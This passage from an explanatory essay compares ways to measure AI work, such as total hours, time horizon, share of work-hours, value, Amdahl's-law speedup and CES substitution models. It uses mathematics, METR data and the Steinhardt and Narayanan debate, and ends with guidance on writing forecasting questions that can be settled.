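Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medallists' objections to become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed many times. Mathematicians came to accept proofs by computer, and also the classification of finite simple groups, which no individual can fully absorb. A whole community may have to interpret an AI's work, as it sometimes does for work by people.

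Some evidence already supports this view. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often a given distance can occur between points in a plane. The proof used deep results from another field, class field theory, which Bloom says combinatorialists have since added to their tools. While trying to understand the disproof of the 1931 problem, Bloom also found a more natural way to see it, using lattices (regular grids of points). In both cases people learned something from the AI's answer that they could use elsewhere.

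Reviewing AI solutions takes additional human work, which no count of solved problems includes. First Proof, another test of AI on research problems, used thirty experts to review 39 solutions, with two or three reviewers for each. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 papers would need about 550 reviewers and between 1,400 and 2,200 reviews. Lean can check whether the proofs are correct in place of reviewers, but somebody still has to find out which papers contain a new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take experts a long time even for a single solution.

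## How to weigh volume of work against harder, open-ended problems

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, commented on Ngo's proposal to rate AI by the length of task it can do. Summarising a 10,000-page book would take a person about a month, and so would doing some original research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Byrnes expected language models to manage the summary soon, if they could not already, but thought they would never manage the research.

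Byrnes once helped design such a lidar, and spent a month or two building up concepts that applied only to that device. After that, if somebody suggested a weaker laser, Byrnes could immediately list what would get better or worse, even if the question had never come up before.

Ngo agreed that one-month tasks would not all become possible at once, but expected them to become possible closer together than people would otherwise think. Ngo also questioned the example of summarizing a book. AI can produce a passable summary early because summaries improve gradually with reading ability. It would be much later before AI could beat the summary a typical expert could write in a month, because the expert would spend that month working out how the book's ideas fit together.

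"Forever" now looks too strong, since language models have solved open mathematical problems that specialists could not. But a computer can check a proof more easily than it can assess whether a month of thinking about lidar was worthwhile.

### What an hour of work leaves out

The number of hours a task takes is a poor guide to how difficult it is, meaning how few people could do it at all, and to whether different people could do parts of it at the same time.

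| Task | Human time | Difficulty | Splits into independent parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering 1,000 invoices | 100 hours | Low | Yes |
| Summarising a 10,000-page book | A month | Low for a passable summary, high for an excellent one | Mostly |
| Researching a new kind of lidar | A month | High | Hardly |
| Answering a string theory question that the physicist Edward Witten finds obvious | A second | Very high | No |

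The last row is another of Byrnes's examples. Witten needs only a second because of decades of study, which the one-second figure ignores.

Splitting a task can also be hard. Another commenter on Ngo's proposal pointed out that in mathematics, finding the right way to break up a problem is often the hard part. Mathematicians had already done much of this splitting for the agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem.

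### Five ways to combine results

The simplest method is to add up the hours, which gives the bulk equivalent from section 1, $E=\sum_i n_i t_i$. This works well for a backlog that somebody wants cleared, because it shows how much labour the job would otherwise need. It works poorly for tasks a computer can easily do in huge numbers. A laptop can multiply a billion pairs of ten-digit numbers in a second. If a person needs a minute for each pair, the laptop does over 8,000 working years of arithmetic every second.

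A forecaster could instead use the time horizon, the longest task that a system completes with some required reliability $r$. With $p(t)$ as in section 5, this is

$$h_r=\max\{t: p(t)\ge r\}$$

The time a task would take a person is useful for deciding how long a job to give an agent without supervision, but long tasks can be easy. If a typist needs four hours to transcribe an hour of speech, a 500-hour archive would take a working year, yet transcription software can almost always finish it. METR would count the archive as many short tasks, but somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins.

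A third measure is the share of a field's work-hours that AI can do. If $D$ is the set of tasks it can do, the share is

$$\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}n_i t_i}{\sum_i n_i t_i}$$

The share of human hours that AI could cover is a good starting point for estimating how much of a job it could take over, and it can differ greatly from the share of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examined 96 of METR's tasks with measured human completion times. The 15 tasks that took people longer than four hours accounted for 74% of the total hours. A system that could do all the others would complete 84% of the tasks but only 26% of the hours.

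Counting users can mislead in the same way. According to slides by Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both figures have probably risen since, but the gap between them shows why hours are a better unit than users.

The share of hours is a poor guide when everything else depends on the remaining work. If AI does 95% of the work on a drug but nobody can run the clinical trial, patients don't get the drug.

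Hours can also be weighted by value:

$$V=\sum_i v_i n_i t_i$$

This measure looks like the wage bill in section 1, but $v_i$ is what the result of an hour's work is worth to somebody, instead of what the worker would have charged. It is the right measure for deciding whether to pay for a system, but it is hard to use in research because people often learn what a result is worth only afterwards. For example, nobody could have picked out the one valuable prediction among 2,000 sperm-cell proteins before running them all. The values also don't add up when results depend on each other, since half a bridge is worth much less than half the value of a whole one.

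The last method looks for the bottleneck. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a calculation that they can share. If a share $s$ of the work becomes $k$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of them a million times faster. Those 90 days shrink to about eight seconds, but the other 10 days remain:

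$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9/1{,}000{,}000}\approx 10$$

The project finishes only ten times sooner. A much weaker tool that made 99% of the work ten times faster would speed up the project almost as much, by a factor of 9.2.

Amdahl's law suits projects in which every step has to happen. It underestimates the speedup when people can do less of the slow step. The biologists studying sperm cells used predictions to choose which experiments to run, so they needed far fewer than 2,000.

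### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Economists describe this kind of replacement with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. In Tadepalli's version, research consists of many tasks, and total output is

$$R=\left(\int_0^1 r(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $r(i)$ is the amount of work done on task $i$, and $\sigma$ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At $\sigma=0$ it doesn't help at all, and the most neglected task sets the output. If $\sigma$ is below 1, people still limit what AI can achieve. When AI does a share $\alpha$ of the tasks in unlimited quantity and $L$ researchers do the rest, output cannot exceed

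$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

At $\sigma=0$ this is Amdahl's limit. The table shows how far the limit rises when AI can do 90% of the tasks.

| $\sigma$ | Highest possible output, relative to people alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times |
| 0.17 | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times |
| 0.61 | 370 times |
| 0.67 | 1,100 times |
| 0.83 | 760,000 times |

All these values except zero come from economic models of AI and growth that Tadepalli cites. Most are based on evidence of how machines replace workers across whole economies. Nobody has estimated $\sigma$ for AI research. In the closest study, Whitfill and Wu examine how well computing power can replace researchers. They find that the two substitute easily if all research computing counts, and not at all if only the largest experiments count. A forecaster who assumes 90% automation can therefore justify almost any ceiling by choosing $\sigma$.

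The ceiling also depends on what people do with the time they save. In the model of software releases in section 7, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of 0.25, even unlimited code raised output by only 26%. If the programmers who no longer had to write code moved to the next stage and doubled the human effort there, output could rise to about 2.5 times its old level.

### Why a million workers are not a million times as fast

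Adding workers to the same problem usually helps less and less, because some of them repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, and forecasters often call it the parallel penalty. If $N$ is the number of equally good workers, then

$$\text{rate of progress}\propto N^{\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

With a $\lambda$ of 1, there is no penalty. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, a hundred times as many workers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast. The penalty might be larger for copies of one AI model than for people, since the copies had the same training and may all try the same idea first.

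Past progress doesn't easily reveal $\lambda$, because research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Tadepalli writes the two effects together:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $\delta$ is a constant, and a larger $\beta$ means that ideas become harder to find more quickly. Because slow progress could come from either a low $\lambda$ or a high $\beta$, economists usually estimate a combined figure, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for chess programs, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. These estimates include any penalty for working in parallel at the scale of past research teams, but not the penalty for suddenly adding a million AI researchers.

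Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the difficulty of organising research could become a serious limit. In the past, shortages of researchers and equipment have usually held technology back more than difficulty in organising them. If AI made research labour grow extremely fast, progress might depend on better ways to divide up the work, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. The Fermat project gives some support for this view, since its agents failed until they had a shared record of their work.

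### Cheaper work against harder work in AI research

The standard economic model of research adds all research labour into one total. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough weak researchers could match any strong one. On that model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates improvements in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, from improvements in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The table uses Tadepalli's equations with a $\sigma$ of 0.5 and sets the output of the human staff without AI to 1. Each column shows how much work the AI system can supply, as a multiple of what the staff can do.

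| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff's | AI labour 100 times the staff's | AI labour 1,000 times the staff's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

Learning to do harder tasks multiplies output by ten when AI labour is plentiful, but adds almost nothing when labour is scarce, because the easier tasks already occupy the system. In the top row, a hundred times as much AI labour raises output only about eightfold.

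Tadepalli uses this model to ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. For that to happen, capability and efficiency must both improve fast enough to score above 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs, both scores exceeded 1 in 49%, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency had the lower score in 80% of the simulations.

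This surprising answer suggests that AI's ability to do longer tasks is growing fast enough, and that the limit is how cheaply it can do the tasks it has already learned.

The evidence on capability is thin, though. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder, and estimates from METR's data that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining work-hours. This estimate uses only the 15 tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower it to about 30%. METR also designed most of the tasks to test AI, so they aren't a representative sample of what researchers do. The longest task took people 18.5 hours. Taken literally, METR's newest horizon of up to 27 hours would mean that AI can already do all of the work, but researchers at AI companies clearly still have work to do.

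The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need. It treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it might not capture the most important consequence of success on hard problems.

### Three systems, five rankings

A hypothetical project shows how much the choice of measure matters. A company with 100 staff wants to develop a new product, which takes three steps in sequence. First, the staff make a million short predictions, at six minutes each. Then they do 37,500 ordinary tasks of eight hours each. Finally, one expert solves a problem that takes five years, and adding more experts doesn't help. At 2,000 working hours a year, the steps take the following amounts of time:

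| Step | Hours of work | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 100,000 | 6 months |
| Day-long tasks | 300,000 | 18 months |
| Hard problem | 10,000 | 5 years |

Three AI systems are available, and each can do only one of the steps. Predictor makes 200 million predictions, including the million that the company needs. Assistant does all the day-long tasks, 90% of them successfully on the first attempt. Solver finds the answer to the hard problem, but has failed at 19 others of the same length. To keep the example simple, all three work instantly and take no time to instruct or check.

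To value their work, suppose the company pays $30 an hour for predictions, $50 for day-long tasks and $100 for the expert, and would pay $2 million for each year sooner it can finish. The million useful predictions are then worth $3 million in wages plus $1 million for the six months saved. The other 199 million predictions are worth nothing to the company.

| Measure | Predictor | Assistant | Solver | Ranking |
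|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 20 million | 300,000 | 10,000 | Predictor, Assistant, Solver |
| Longest task at 90% reliability | 6 minutes | 8 hours | None | Assistant, Predictor, Solver |
| Share of the project's hours | 24% | 73% | 2% | Assistant, Predictor, Solver |
| Value | $4 million | $18 million | $11 million | Assistant, Solver, Predictor |
| Speed-up of the whole project | 1.08 times | 1.27 times | 3.5 times | Solver, Assistant, Predictor |

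Ranking the systems by total hours of work gives the opposite order from ranking them by how much sooner the company finishes. The hard problem accounts for 2% of the work but 71% of the seven years, because people can't divide it among themselves. Anyone who uses Amdahl's law should therefore calculate $s$ from calendar time rather than hours worked.

The ranking by value depends on how urgent the project is. If finishing a year sooner were worth more than $4 million, Solver would be worth more than Assistant. If the company had no use for the answer, Solver would be worth nothing, however hard the problem was.

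None of these rankings settles which system is the best evidence about future AI. Solver's success shows that AI can solve such a problem, but a company that gave Solver another one would have little reason to expect an answer. Assistant's record makes its work next month much easier to predict. Predictor's 200 million results add very little to what its first few thousand showed.

### The case for volume

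Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, made the best-known estimate of how much work copies of a single model could do. A company that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a very large number of copies of it. Steinhardt started from GPT-3, released in 2020. The computing power used to train it could have produced about 900 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. People think at about 380 words a minute, by one estimate, and a word is 1.33 tokens on average, so this comes to

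$$\frac{9\times10^{11}}{380\times 1.33\times 525{,}600}\approx 3{,}400\ \text{years}$$

Steinhardt expected the cost of training a model to grow relative to the cost of running it, and forecast that the company behind a leading model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work (range 400,000 to 10 million). If each copy worked five times as fast as a person, the work would take 2.4 months. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* calculates that matching that in the same time would take about 40 million people, nearly the whole labour force of Germany.

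These years count time spent producing words, without sleep or weekends, so like OpenAI's agent-workdays, they measure running time rather than completed tasks. Steinhardt named three obstacles to using such a workforce. The model would be worse than people at some tasks, experiments would still take time and money, and it might work for only a few human days before needing correction. It would therefore help most with work that people can split in advance into parts it does reliably, or that a program can check. Steinhardt gave mathematics as the best example and expected the 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. That part of the forecast has come true early. OpenAI's 10,000 agents took only about 100 years of running time, counted the same way, to prove their result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

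Volume can also make rare successes dependable. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance $q$ of success, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000. But this helps only if $q$ is above zero and somebody can easily pick out the correct attempt. GPT-6 Astra's 172 failures on 56 of Bloom's conjectures suggest that for some problems $q$ is very small, and attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. A commenter on *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* similarly objects that past a certain point more copies may not help, because some learning needs a long sequence of thoughts or real-world experiments.

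### The case for the slowest step

Narayanan (2026) defends the opposite emphasis in *What will be left for us to work on?* The talk builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, but over decades, because organisations have to change before they can make full use of it. Factory owners who only replaced steam engines with electric generators gained little. It took about 40 years to work out how to rearrange factories around electric power.

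Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code is perhaps a third of the work in software. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks the other two thirds may be growing.

The slowest step can also lie outside the company that uses the AI. Narayanan points out that clinical trials of a new treatment often need thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If the laboratory work before a ten-year trial takes four years, doing it instantly cuts the total from 14 years to 10. Oettl (2026) draws the same contrast between fields in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*. Testing a drug or a chip requires physical work, while an AI can write and test software thousands of times entirely on a computer.

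Still, a slow step delays each project more than it limits how much a field achieves. If AI helped companies choose better drug candidates and the failure rate in clinical trials fell from about 90% to 80%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model used class field theory to disprove Erdős's conjecture about distances between points. That result undercuts another part of Narayanan's argument, the claim in the July 2026 talk that language models seem nowhere close to finding surprising connections between unrelated fields. Narayanan's claim that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify is better supported, since a proof is easy to verify.

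Narayanan's team also found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because a system that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks can do those tasks unsupervised, while one that fails unpredictably 30% of the time can't be left unsupervised on any of them.

Steinhardt accepts that experiments and supervision slow AI down, and Narayanan accepts that AI could speed up any work a computer can check. They disagree mainly about how much of the world's important work is like mathematics. For mathematics and much of software, a forecaster should give a lot of weight to volume, because attempts are easy to check and the work can often be divided into separate parts. In medicine, volume should get much less weight until there is evidence that AI shortens trials or makes them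 succeed more often.

### Writing a forecasting question that can be settled

"Will AI do a month of human work by the end of 2027?" is a bad question because the answer depends on whether hours from many small tasks can be added together. If they can, software that enters invoices did a month of work long ago. If the month has to be a single project that an agent finishes reliably on its own, the answer could be no.

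Even a more precise question can go wrong if the measurement changes, as happened with Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon when METR moved to harder tasks. A question should therefore specify the exact set of tasks and what happens if nobody publishes a result.

The question should also specify how people were timed. METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else. Tadepalli notes that METR considers its times closer to a lower bound because of these incentives. Most testers could not use AI assistants, but those who attempted the machine-learning research problems could. In one collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks, 39% of human attempts failed, so the question has to specify whether failures count.

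A question that avoids most of these problems could read:

> Before 1 January 2028, will one AI system complete at least 10 of the 20 software tasks in a named, unpublished set, with one attempt at each and no human help after the initial instructions?

The conditions would go below the question. For example, three professionals who are new to the code attempt each task without AI. At least two finish, and the geometric mean of their times is between 40 and 80 hours. Two reviewers judge whether the work is good enough to use, without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. The AI may spend up to $10,000 on each task. If the organisation that owns the tasks publishes no result by the deadline, the question is void.

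The question is about the number of completed tasks because nobody can observe a system's true success rate. A system that succeeds at exactly half of all such tasks would complete at least 10 of 20 only 59% of the time, so forecasters must allow for luck, but they will not have to argue about the answer.

Such a question is expensive to settle, which is a good reason to ask about a week of work before asking about a year. If 20 tasks take 60 hours on average, timing three people on each task takes 3,600 hours, or $360,000 at $100 an hour.

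Questions about volume should count only results that pass a stated check and that somebody asked for before the system produced them. Questions about open problems need a list fixed in advance, as Bloom's 68 conjectures were, and a rule for who gets credit when a person and an AI solve one together. A forecaster who cares about the pace of progress should ask about final outcomes, such as the number of new drugs that regulators approve in a year, because agents can log any number of hours without changing those outcomes.
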